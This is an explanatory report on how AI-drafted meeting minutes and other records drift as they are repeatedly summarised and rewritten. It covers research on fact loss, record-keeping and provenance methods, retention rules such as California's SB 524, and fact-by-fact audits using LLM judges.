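If *a* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to an attractor at *I*/(1 − *a*). With *I* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, the attractor is 4. A text that starts at 8 moves to 6, then 5, then 4.5, while one that starts at 0 moves to 2, then 3, then 3.5. The shifts get smaller as the text approaches the attractor, so the constant bias in the earlier table would overstate the change in a long chain.

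Perez and colleagues found that the pull was weakest when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, stronger when they had to take inspiration from it, and strongest when they had to continue it. If this also holds for office documents, asking an AI tool to base this year's report on last year's would pull the text more strongly towards the tool's own tendencies than asking it to reword a paragraph. The models are now old, and the researchers didn't track facts. They also showed that a model's first output can be a poor guide to its later ones. In one task, Mistral 7B at first produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic.

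Facts can change as well as disappear. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, the text described a bus receiving a $50,000 fine, and after 100 rounds, a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation. Translation through French, German or Dutch did far less damage.

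In a smaller test, the models rephrased 30 news articles in English, and the articles' factual accuracy was still falling after 100 rounds, whereas the losses in the library article soon levelled off. Perhaps a chain that mainly deletes details eventually runs out of fragile ones, while a chain that alters them can keep going. In translation, tighter instructions and a lower temperature both reduced the damage. At a temperature near zero, accuracy slipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. These models had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the best current ones.

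*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, July 2026) suggests that much of this distortion is avoidable. Zeng passed invented work briefs, each containing twelve facts, through six AI handovers, and every model in the chain had to reissue the complete brief. DeepSeek-v4-flash, the stronger of the two models tested, preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in all five message formats. It preserved all of them when it wrote in ordinary prose and was told to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly.

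The weaker model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, did much worse, and the format mattered more:

| Format | Facts preserved after the first handover | After the sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with the instruction to convey every fact | 96.2% | 81.7% |
| A form with six fixed headings | 80.0% | about 75% |

The weak model lost a fifth of the facts when fitting them into the form, but lost few after that. Zeng suggests that fixed headings give each fact a stable place. A well-designed template might likewise preserve decisions and conditions from one record to the next, provided the first writer puts them under the right headings.

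Ghafouri and Ferrara found losses where Zeng found near-perfect copying, probably mainly because the instructions differed. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chain had to pick out what was important at every step, while Zeng's had to keep everything. Zeng did not test handovers that shorten the text. Copying a decision from the minutes into a case system resembles Zeng's task, so a capable model should do it well. Turning minutes into a briefing, or briefings into an annual report, means shortening the text. A better model can choose more sensibly what to keep, but it still has to leave things out.

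### Errors that arrive from earlier steps

A model that copies text accurately also preserves its mistakes. In another test with the weak model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third handover. The wrong name was still there after the sixth handover in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format, which is about as often as correct names survived. The error did not detectably damage the other eleven facts, but the model had no way to tell from the rest of the brief that the name was wrong. Similarly, a later model that reads "will save £2 million" in the depot minute can't tell that the manager said "could save up to".

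Commercial AI scribes also pass on errors from earlier steps. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, described earlier, used 20 scripted interpreting mistakes in five consultations in English and Spanish. The table shows how many reached each scribe's notes.

| Interpreter's mistake | Scripted | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left something out | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Replaced something | 7 | 4 | 4 |
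| Added something | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 12 |

Some omissions became false statements. One patient mentioned not hearing well and sometimes having ringing in one ear, but the interpreter passed on only the ringing. Scribe A then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems". In another consultation, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient answered no, and both notes recorded that the patient had denied having either. A doctor who later suspected internal bleeding would think that someone had already asked the patient about black stools.

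Scribe A also repaired two of the omissions. The interpreter failed to mention a child's wheezing and the yellow crust on a rash, but both appeared in Scribe A's notes, presumably because it had picked them up from the Spanish. This was possible only because the recording contained the original words as well as the interpreter's version.

The test is too small to give a reliable rate. If the 20 mistakes were a random sample, 11 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and the difference between 11 and 12 isn't meaningful. The totals also fall to 9 and 11 if you count the false denials as the scribes' own inventions. The researchers tested the scribes in August 2025, and vendors have probably changed their models since. The study covers only the step from conversation to note, so it doesn't show what later readers or tools did with the errors.

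### Uncertainty absorption and human retelling

Organisations passed on conclusions without the evidence long before AI. In *Organizations*, March and Simon (1958) called this "uncertainty absorption", where someone draws an inference from evidence and then communicates the inference instead of the evidence. Much of it is necessary, because a chief executive can't read every valuation and route plan behind a depot closure. But someone who receives only "£2 million" can't judge how reliable the figure is and has to trust whoever produced it.

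A chief executive can phone the officer who wrote a briefing and ask how sure she is of a figure in it. But if an AI tool wrote the briefing from an AI-drafted minute, the officer who sent it may know no more about the figure than the chief executive does. Her approval may still make the figure look like her professional judgement.

Official inquiries have found uncertainty disappearing in this way, with serious consequences. After the loss of the space shuttle, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that explanations and supporting information dropped out as analysis moved up NASA's hierarchy. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *PowerPoint*, the board observed that a senior manager could read one of the slides without realising that it "addresses a life-threatening situation". *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) cites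 a similar finding by RAND, a research organisation, about the 2002 American intelligence estimate on weapons in Iraq. The estimate's executive summary omitted several qualifiers from the full report, and as the conclusions moved up the chain of command, officials treated them as more definite.

Graeber and colleagues also measured the effect in experiments with more than 5,000 people. Some participants listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on, with a bonus that depended on how faithfully they retold it. Others heard either the original or a retold version and reported what they believed. The researchers varied whether the forecast predicted a rise or a fall, and whether it sounded reliable or unreliable. Retelling weakened the effect of the prediction on listeners' beliefs by 34%. It weakened the effect of reliability by 91%, so listeners could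 barely tell a reliable forecast from an unreliable one.

This happened after a single retelling, by people with a financial incentive to be accurate. As with Gemini's texts about sweeteners, the two kinds of forecast became more alike, and the average impression of reliability did not change. A council that went back to human summaries would therefore still have the problem, although an officer working from the written minute should do better than someone speaking from memory.

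When the researchers asked them afterwards, participants remembered how reliable the forecast was, and most considered this as important as the prediction, but it hadn't come to mind while they were talking. When people saw a reminder on the recording screen to pass on both the prediction and its reliability, the difference in loss disappeared. An organisation could remind its staff and AI tools in a similar way, for example by adding a line to the briefing template for how firm each estimate is and who made it.

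Distortions can also spread from the records into the rest of an organisation's memory. Once the finance officer has put £2 million into the budget, managers plan around it and members start to remember it as the agreed figure. If a clerk later corrects the minute, the budget and the managers' plans stay the same until someone changes them too.

### When AI search retrieves AI text

Many AI assistants answer questions by searching a collection of documents and writing from the passages they find. If the search tool ranks AI-written passages above human-written ones, the assistant will tend to draw on AI summaries instead of the human-written records they came from, and its answer may then be added to the same archive.

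*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 search models on 14 collections of human-written passages and AI versions with the same meaning. These models convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then rank the passages by how well their lists match the question's. The researchers scored the top five results by subtracting the AI share from the human share, giving higher places more weight. A score of −0.1 means that AI passages had 55% of the weighted places and human ones 45%.

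Five of the models were trained mainly on questions paired with relevant passages. They favoured the AI versions in all 70 combinations of model and collection, and the preference was statistically significant in 61. The scores ranged from −0.01, almost even, to −0.34, which gives AI text about two-thirds of the places. The other eight models had no common preference. One general-purpose model, BCE, favoured human text in 12 of the 14 collections, while another, GTE, favoured AI text in nearly all of them.

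To test whether the training was responsible, Huang and colleagues took three models that had not learned from such examples and trained them on a standard set. All three then ranked AI text higher than before. In one collection, the share of places that one model gave to human passages fell from 64% to about 51%. This is probably because the passages marked as relevant in the training data tend to be more fluent than the rest, so the models learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance, and AI text is usually fluent. However, the link between fluency and ranking was very weak for individual passages, so other features of the text probably matter too.

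Older search tools that match keywords are less predictable. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) cites earlier work in which these tools did not consistently rank AI text above or below human text. An organisation could test its own search by adding AI paraphrases of a few hundred old documents to a test copy of the archive and counting how often the paraphrase ranks above the original.

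For most archives, the amount of AI text may matter more than any bias in the search tool. If half the relevant documents are AI-written, they will make up about half the results of a neutral search, and 55% with a tool that has a score of −0.1. If AI drafts nine-tenths of new records, even a neutral search will return mostly AI text within a few years. These experiments also compared passages with the same meaning, whereas in a real archive the AI minute may omit Reid's objection while her original email contains it. A search for objections to the closures should then favour the email, but an officer who asks only how much the closures will save is less likely to see it.

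### Accumulation in real archives

None of these experiments followed a real organisation's records over months or years. The claim that small distortions build up in an archive is therefore an inference from separate findings about single drafts, human review, artificial chains and search tools.

How much small distortions build up depends largely on how often people rewrite a decision without opening an earlier version, and on the share of errors they correct each time. Nobody appears to have measured either in a working office. If a condition has a 90% chance of surviving each rewriting, it has an 81% chance of reaching the annual report after two summaries, and one check against the minute could restore it if it were lost. If AI assistants routinely write new reports from old ones, the same condition might go through ten rewritings in a few years, and its chance of surviving would fall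 to 35%.

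## Keeping a traceable history of each record

Before writing the annual report, an officer can check the source only if the council still has it and she can find it. An auditor who wants to know whether a sentence in the minutes came from a speaker, the LLM or the clerk also needs every version of the text and some way of telling how each led to the next. The council has to decide what to keep before anyone knows which minutes will matter.

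### What to keep

The table lists what someone would need to reconstruct how the depot minute came about. The dates and details are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Item | Depot meeting | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 48 minutes of audio from 4 March | What people said |
| Machine transcript | The text file sent to the LLM | What the LLM had to work with |
| Prompt and template | "Summarise in under 50 words", with headings for decisions and actions | What staff told the LLM to keep |
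| Model version and settings | The vendor's February release | Which other records came from the same set-up |
| Untouched AI draft | "The closures will save £2 million" | What the LLM wrote |
| Human edits | The clerk corrected one name on 5 March | What people changed |
| Approval | The committee, on 15 April, without amendment | Who accepted the text, and when |

A transcript can replace the recording only if someone has checked it against the audio. Otherwise nobody can later tell a speaker's words from a speech recognition error.

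Suppose the closures save only £1.2 million, and two years later an auditor asks who promised £2 million. In the recording, she hears the operations manager say that closing both depots "could save up to £2 million". She then looks for where "could" became "will".

| Transcript | AI draft | Approved minute | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| will | will | will | Speech recognition |
| could | will | will | The LLM, and nobody corrected it |
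| could | could | will | The clerk or the committee |
| could | will | could | The LLM, but the clerk corrected it |

The depot minute matches the second row. Without the unedited draft, the auditor could not rule out the third row, so she would not know whether to change the LLM's instructions or speak to the clerk.

She also finds that the six-month review is in the transcript but not in the draft. The template had no heading for conditions, which may be why the LLM left the review out. Because the council recorded which template it used for each meeting, she can find the other minutes that used this one and check whether they are missing conditions too.

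The prompt and model version are not enough to recreate a missing draft, because the wording can vary between runs and the vendor may have since withdrawn the model.

### Version control and hashes

Version control software saves each version of a document, with the time and author of each change, and shows the differences between any two versions. Its history starts with the first version it receives. Some of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study looked over the AI draft and then pasted it into the council's case system. The case system would have no trace of any edits they made before pasting, so the drafting tool needs to save the draft before anyone can change it.

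An administrator with full access might still alter an old version. Cryptographic hashes make this detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same hash, but replacing "could" with "will" gives a completely different one. Finding a second file with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

A council can link the hashes in a chain, so that each one depends on all the files before it. If *d*₁ is the transcript, *d*₂ the AI draft, *d*₃ the edited draft and *d*₄ the approved minute, then

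*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *d*ₖ)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. If someone later changes the AI draft, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄ no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole archive could recalculate all of them, so the council should also put the latest hash somewhere she can't change it, for example by printing it in the next meeting's agenda or sending it to an outside timestamping service.

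Even a harmless change, such as converting the minute from Word to PDF, produces a new hash, so an archive that converts old files has to hash the new copies and document the conversion. If the council deletes the recording but keeps its hash, it can still confirm that a councillor's private copy is genuine, but it can't recover the audio from the hash.

Provenance of this kind protects inaccurate minutes as well as accurate ones. The council could prove that nobody had changed the depot minute since 15 April, but the minute would still misstate the saving.

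### PROV and content credentials

A briefing, an annual report and a set of minutes may sit in three different systems, and hashes alone do not show how they are related. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a common vocabulary for describing these relationships. PROV describes a record's history in terms of entities (such as documents), the activities that use or produce them, and the agents responsible, which can be people, organisations or software.

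| PROV relation | Depot example |
|---|---|
| used | The drafting step used the transcript and the template |
| wasGeneratedBy | The drafting step produced the AI draft |
| wasAssociatedWith | The LLM carried out the drafting, and the clerk did the editing |
| wasDerivedFrom | The minute came from the AI draft, and the briefing came from the minute |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The clerk worked for the committee |

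Software can follow these relations from one system to another. An officer who finds £2 million in the minute, the briefing and the annual report could see that the figure in the briefing and the report came from the minute. After correcting the minute, a clerk could list the documents that repeat the mistake. But this works only if people or their software enter the relations, and PROV does not test whether an entry is true, so someone could record that the clerk reviewed a draft she never opened.

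Content credentials add a signature to the history. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Software attaches a statement to a file, listing the tool that made the file, later changes and its source files. The statement includes a hash of the content, and the software signs the statement with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

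A valid signature shows that whoever holds the key vouched for that statement and that nobody has altered the content since. A resident who receives the minutes as a PDF could use the signature to confirm that they came from the council. If she copies a paragraph into an email, the copied text will not include the credential. People can also remove credentials from a file, so a missing one does not show that a document is fake.

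### Linking each sentence to the recording

Links from the sentences of a summary to the matching places in the source do not prove that the summary is accurate either, but they make it much quicker to check. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, describe a tool of this kind called VoicesView. It summarises what members of the public told the city councils of Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Seattle, and it draws on 1,939 comments from 110 meetings. It works as follows:

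1. Software transcribes the councils' published recordings, separates the speakers and picks out the public comments.
2. A resident types in an issue, and the tool retrieves the ten comments that match it best. For four suggested issues, such as housing, the researchers chose the comments themselves.
3. The tool removes private individuals' names, street addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from the text.
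4. Gemini 3 Flash Preview summarises the ten comments. Its instructions are to cite a comment for every claim, to describe disagreements, and never to invent dates, votes, names or outcomes.
5. When the resident clicks a citation, the tool opens the full comment and cues the council's video to the point where it begins.

The link to the video matters because the transcript may be wrong. Yan and colleagues point out that speech recognition sometimes invents text during long stretches without speech. If the citations led only to the transcript, a resident would see that the summary matched it and might never discover that nobody had said the invented text.

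A citation can lead a reader only to comments that the tool retrieved. When the researchers searched with short queries such as "housing", only 49% of the retrieved comments were relevant. The share rose to 84.4% when they had an LLM write an imaginary comment on the issue and searched for real comments that resembled it, but a typical set of ten would still include one or two irrelevant comments. If forty people had spoken about an issue, the summary would cover at most ten of them, and its citations would not lead a reader to the other thirty.

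After the researchers tested VoicesView with 72 residents, the share who felt that local government heard their own voice rose from 28% to 46%. This increase doesn't show that the summaries were accurate, and the surveys did not measure whether residents who followed the links found more errors. Many people may never follow such links. *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something* (Saunders, 2026) cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which only 23 had ever checked a source that an AI tool cited.

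If the depot minute linked to the recording, the clerk could click on "The closures will save £2 million" and, a few seconds later, hear the manager say "could save up to". But no sentence in the minute mentions Councillor Reid, so no link leads to her objection. To find it, the clerk would have to look for parts of the recording that the minute doesn't link to.

### What archives tell agencies to keep

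Government archives have started to decide which files from AI tools count as official records. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), a memo the US National Archives (NARA) sent to federal agencies in August, covers prompts, outputs and audit trails, which are logs of who did what in a system. NARA considers an AI meeting summary a likely federal record if staff circulate it or it serves as the official record of the meeting. A saved prompt is a likely record if staff circulate it or use it for official purposes beyond their own convenience.

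Agencies can delete much of the rest. According to FedScoop, they do not have to keep private AI meeting notes made for someone's personal convenience. GovExec (2026) reported that an audit trail does not become a record just because the AI system retains it, but would become one if the agency used it in an investigation. Software vendor Qflow's blog post *NARA Says AI Use Doesn't Automatically Create Federal Records* adds that an existing schedule lets agencies destroy "intermediary records" once they have created the next version. An unedited AI draft could well fall into that category. If an agency destroyed the draft, an auditor would have the official summary but could not tell which of its errors the LLM had made.

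The March 2025 version of the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* told agencies to weigh the risks when deciding which AI outputs to keep, and which of the prompts, inputs and sources behind them. The archive updated its guidance that June, according to RIMPA's *Managing Records Created with AI Technologies in Government* (2025).

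The New Zealand Government's *Records managements for AI* discusses a team that uses AI to summarise recordings of its internal meetings. The team may need to keep the edits that staff accepted, a brief note of which tool they used and, if anyone relies on it, the summary. An auditor could use the final text and a full list of edits to reconstruct the AI's draft, but could not find what the draft had left out, because these records do not include the recording.

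Other rules assign responsibility. The Government of Western Australia's *Artificial intelligence and record keeping* (2026) calls for a documented line of responsibility for confirming that records are accurate, and for human oversight when agencies dispose of them. A policy from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions makes the organiser of each meeting responsible for keeping and deleting its recordings and transcripts, and for making sure that recording does not start by default. Organisers know how sensitive their meetings were, but a department with thousands of organisers will probably end up with very uneven archives.

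### California's law on police reports

California has a much stricter rule for police reports. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) explains that some officers now use software, such as Axon's Draft One, that writes a first draft from body-camera audio. The digital rights group EFF spent a year criticising the companies that sell these tools, and supported a bill to regulate them. It argued that the technology was "deliberately built to obscure" which parts of a finished report AI had written, so that it would be hard to tell whether an officer lied about which words were hers.

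The governor signed the bill, SB 524, in October 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces the enacted text. If anyone uses AI to write any part of an official report, the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. The law defines the first draft as the text that AI produced on its own, so saving a version the officer has edited would not be enough. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video or audio went into the report. The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are correct.

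A defence lawyer who obtains both versions can therefore see what the officer changed. She may find it harder to learn what the AI left out, because the new section requires the agency to identify the footage but sets no period for keeping it. The section also does not mention prompts or successive edits. The law firm LCW told its clients in *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports* that agencies must keep all drafts and record who made each change, but the enacted text requires them to keep only the first draft and record only the name of the person who used the AI.

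SB 524 also provides that an AI draft is not the officer's statement, so an agency can keep the draft as evidence of how the report was produced without treating the AI's mistakes as the officer's testimony. A council worried about keeping several versions of its minutes could adopt a similar rule that only the approved minutes count as the record of what the committee decided.

### A transcript that nobody had checked

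In April 2026, a federal judge in California refused to consider an AI transcript because nobody had shown that it was reliable. The case, *Camarillo Hospitality v. G6 Hospitality*, was a dispute between motel franchisees and their franchisor over money from online bookings. The court had ordered the two sides' lawyers to meet and narrow their differences, and the transcription service Otter.ai recorded their meeting on Microsoft Teams. According to Saunders, nobody in the meeting had started the recording or knew about it, and both sides later received an email offering them the transcript.

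Camarillo's lawyers filed the transcript, arguing that it contained admissions by G6. G6's lawyer replied that recording him without his consent had broken California law. Lathrop GPM's *California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause Regarding Civil Contempt* reports that the court found both sides generally knew little about Otter, how it worked or whether its record was accurate. Judge Jennifer Thurston wrote in the order, as quoted by Saunders, that "no party has made any effort to demonstrate its accuracy or trustworthiness".

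The judge did not find that the transcript was wrong or rule out AI transcripts in general. Camarillo also won part of its motion without the transcript. According to Buchalter's *Camarillo Hospitality LLC v. G6 Hospitality LLC* (2026), the judge found that G6 had failed to release $406,958, and nobody disputed that failure. She ordered G6 to pay the money within 48 hours or explain why she should not hold the company in contempt.

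Signatures and hashes could have shown that the file came from Otter and that nobody had edited it, but that would have answered only part of the judge's objection. To show that the transcript was accurate, someone would have had to compare it with the audio or, failing that, with the memories of people who were there. An organisation that expects to rely on a transcript should check it while the audio still exists and participants still remember what was said.

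AI summaries raise a further difficulty because they are not meant to reproduce the speakers' exact words. According to FordHarrison's *Virtual Termination Meetings and AI*, one question in *Waninger v. Marathon Engineering*, a lawsuit over a dismissal, is whether a court can admit such a summary as evidence and, if so, for what purpose.

### The case for keeping less

Many lawyers would tell an organisation to keep as little of this history as it can. In an American lawsuit, each side usually has to give the other its relevant documents, a process called discovery. Thomas and Pregasen (2026), in *AI Meeting Assistants*, point out that the other side could ask for every version of a meeting record that an AI tool produces, any of which could contradict other evidence. They recommend deleting recordings automatically after a short period unless someone has a good reason to keep them.

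The Waninger case illustrates the danger for employers. Lindsay Waninger's employer dismissed her on a video call that an AI notetaker was transcribing. She alleges that the tool kept transcribing after she left and later sent her a link to the transcript, in which one supervisor hoped that her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". If her allegation is true, she found out about the remark because of the transcript, but employers' lawyers can take the case as a reason to record less. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) recommends restricting recording in particularly sensitive discussions and turning off automatic sharing.

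Privacy is a better reason to delete recordings. A social worker's recording of a home visit may include a child, a neighbour and a relative's medical history, although only a few sentences of it are needed for the case note. European and British data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need. Removing names gives only limited protection. VoicesView redacts the names of private individuals, but anyone who opens the video can still see who is speaking. Collecting the data may itself be unlawful. In August 2026 a judge allowed some privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed, including those about intercepting conversations and collecting voice data (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026)).

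Recording may also change what people say. Foley & Lardner's *How Legal and Compliance Can Shape Governance, Retention, and Risk Mitigation* warns that employees may avoid raising problems or tone down their remarks, and White & Case expects the same of directors. Neither firm cites measurements. If they are right, a perfect record could be worse than a short one, because Councillor Reid might not have objected at all if the meeting was being recorded. The effect is probably small in council meetings that are already on video, and larger in a board meeting about a takeover or a conference about a child at risk.

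Some of the legal advice protects the organisation more than the people at the meeting. Doug Raymond, a lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say*, wants minutes that are accurate but also have "the emphasis that the board would like". That may be good advice for a board that expects a lawsuit, but it shifts the framing of the record, and anyone trying to detect drift would find that shift almost impossible to prove if the transcript and drafts were deleted.

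Deletion also has legal risks. White & Case warns of spoliation, which means destroying evidence an organisation had a duty to preserve. Once a lawsuit or investigation is likely, the organisation needs a legal hold, an instruction to suspend its normal deletion schedule. It can't safely delete its AI drafts after a complaint arrives.

### Compromises

An organisation doesn't have to choose between keeping every recording and keeping none. The table compares three policies for recordings.

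| Policy | Benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the recording a fixed time after approval | People can check the minute before they approve it, and the organisation holds little personal data | Nobody can investigate an error that comes to light later |
| Seal the recording, so that two officials must agree to open it | Evidence survives for later disputes, and few people can browse it | A court can still order disclosure, and the personal data remains at risk of a leak |
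| Keep a random sample for audits | The organisation can estimate how often its minutes are wrong | Most disputed minutes have no recording |

Suppose the council deletes the depot recording on 15 May, a month after approving the minute. If collections on the east side start to fail in September, nobody can use the recording to prove that Reid predicted it. The council could reduce this risk by linking the deletion date to the decision instead of the meeting, so that it kept the recording until it had carried out the six-month review. A person would have to set the date, because software working from the faulty minute would have no record of the committee's request for a review.

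Sampling is better for finding patterns than for settling disputes. If a council holds 400 meetings a year and keeps 40 recordings at random, there is only a 10% chance that it has the recording for any one disputed minute. But if 20 of the 400 minutes contain a serious omission, there is an 88% chance that the sample includes at least one. The council should draw the sample after approving the minutes. If clerks knew in advance which meetings an auditor might check, they would probably take more care over those, and the sample would make the archive look better than it is.

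Another option is to keep only the parts of the recording that the minute links to, such as the manager's estimate. This saves storage and removes most of the personal data, but it also destroys evidence of what the minute leaves out, such as Reid's objection.

The untouched draft, the prompt, the template and the list of edits are easier to keep than the recording. They take up almost no space, and the draft usually contains much less personal data than the recording or the full transcript. For routine committees, a council could reasonably keep these text files for as long as the minutes, delete most recordings on a fixed date and seal a random sample for audits. It could then always check what its staff had changed in a draft, but for most meetings it could not check what the LLM had left out after the recordings were deleted.

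## Comparing records with their sources to detect drift

An organisation that has kept its recordings, drafts and earlier versions still has to compare them with the records it approved. A diff audit systematically compares a record with its source or an earlier version to find changes in meaning. Ordinary software can do much of this comparison for a revised policy, but minutes need a different method.

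### Where word-by-word comparison works

Diff software looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, then marks everything else as deleted or inserted. In the expenses policy described earlier, it would highlight all five changes. The officer can compare each one with the finance committee's decision and reverse the four that nobody ordered.

LLMs are less dependable at finding deletions, even when given both texts. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at finding insertions, depending on the type of text, but did far worse at finding deletions. Newer models may do better, but diff software finds every deletion and costs almost nothing to run. It can't interpret the changes, so the officer has to notice for herself that a new definition of "staff" affects clauses the software left unmarked.

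The same software is nearly useless for minutes. The depot meeting lasted 48 minutes, or about 7,200 words at 150 words a minute, and the written minute has only 27 words. The software would mark more than 7,100 words as deleted, including Councillor Reid's objection. It would also mark every harmless paraphrase, and the change from "could" to "will" would stand out no more than any other.

### Checking minutes fact by fact

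For a summary, the audit has to compare facts instead of words. A person, an LLM or both can follow this procedure:

1. List the facts in the source without looking at the record. Each should be a single claim with just enough context to make sense on its own, and should keep any hedge, condition or speaker's name.
2. Grade the importance of each fact using written rules, still without looking at the record.
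3. List the facts in the record in the same way.
4. Look for each record fact in the source. A fact with no support there is an addition.
5. Look for each important source fact in the record. If it is missing, that is an omission.
6. Where a fact appears in both, compare how certain it is, whether it requires, advises or permits something, and who said it.
7. Send every difference to a person, together with the matching passages.

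The reading order matters because someone who reads the minute first is likely to look for the facts it contains. Kirstein and colleagues use a similar definition of a fact in their summarising method, but a council should not copy their extraction prompt unchanged, because it discards hedged statements. To check whether the level of certainty has changed, an auditor can use the blind comparison in both orders that Belem and colleagues used.

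Applied to the depot minute, the procedure gives these results:

| Fact in the recording | Importance | In the minute? | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operations manager said the closures could save up to £2 million | High | As "will save £2 million" | Certainty inflation and a missing attribution |
| The saving depends on sale prices and driving distances | High | No | Omission |
| Councillor Reid objected that crews already finish late | High | No | Omission |
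| Reid warned that longer journeys would mean missed collections | High | No | Omission |
| The committee approved the closures | High | Yes | None |
| The approval was subject to a review in six months | High | No | Omission |
| The operations manager is to proceed | High | Yes | None |
| Someone asked for the heating to be turned down | Low | No | None that matters |

An auditor who checked only the minute's own statements would find the problem with the £2 million and nothing else, because the other statements are true. She finds the four omissions only by working from the recording to the minute. The clerk could then correct it:

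> Depot closures. The operations manager estimated that closing two depots could save up to £2 million, depending on sale prices and driving distances. Councillor Reid objected that crews already finish late and that longer journeys would mean missed collections. The committee approved the closures, subject to a review in six months. Action: operations manager to proceed.

This version has 56 words, but the council had asked for fewer than 50 in its prompt. If the clerk corrects the minute but not the prompt, the next minute may well have the same gaps.

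### How well LLM judges do the checking

Fox and colleagues tested LLM judges on 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had a single planted error (a missing, added or altered fact). Eight versions of a judge read the transcript and the notes. The researchers measured how often the judge scored the flawed note below the complete one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

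Rewording the instructions, asking the judge eight times and using software to improve the prompt did not make the judges usable for finding omissions. Letting the model reason at greater length helped with some prompts, but listing the transcript's facts and checking each one helped more. The table shows how this worked when the judge saw one note at a time.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
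|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps for listing and checking facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| A single prompt that lists the facts and then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. The version with separate steps cost about $0.45 a note and identified the missing fact. The single prompt cost about a tenth of that but returned only a score, so a person would have to find the problem.

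An audit should report which facts are missing, because an average hides them. The separate-steps method found an average of 95.3% of the listed facts in complete notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes the percentage. In part of the test, flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same rate of false alarms.

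If omissions are uncommon, many of the flags will still be wrong. Suppose 100 of a council's 1,000 minutes have a serious omission. At the rates in the table, the separate-steps method would correctly flag about 25 of them and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 900. The single prompt would correctly flag 37 and wrongly flag 56. Someone would need to check the flagged minutes for either list to be much use.

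The rates also changed when Fox and colleagues moved from constructed notes to 261 notes from commercial scribes. The separate-steps method flagged 22.4% of notes in which an earlier review had confirmed no error, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags may have been right, since the earlier review was strict and could have missed real omissions. Resetting the single prompt's cut-off reduced its false alarms to 5.2%, and it then caught 32.2% of the omissions. A council would have to set its cut-offs using its own minutes.

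Checks can also miss an omission when the same fact appears elsewhere in the record. Fox and colleagues removed the main statement of a fact from 57 notes but left a restatement elsewhere, and the separate-steps method flagged none of them. Suppose a council's approval depends on a depot review, but the minute records the decision only as "approved" and lists "arrange depot review" under actions. A check of the whole minute would find the review, but someone who copied only the decision into a briefing would leave out the condition. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, though they have not tested this.

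People miss most planted errors too. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions. They caught about the same share of objective errors, which is evidence against the common belief that omissions are especially hard for people to notice. These results may not apply to the minutes of a long meeting, which are quite different from a short message to a patient.

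### COVERAGE-TRACE

In November 2026, Karkehabadi and colleagues published COVERAGE-TRACE, a method that replaces one fact in the source and measures how much a model's probability for the summary falls, rather than asking the model whether anything is missing. To check whether a minute covers the six-month review, you would change "six months" to "two years" in the transcript. The minute's probability should fall if it mentions a review in six months and barely change if it leaves the review out.

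The calculation uses the probability that an LLM gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word). For a summary *S* of *T* tokens and a source *X*, the average log-likelihood is

ℓ(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*s*ₜ | *X*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁)

If *X*′ is the source with one fact replaced, the effect of the replacement is

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

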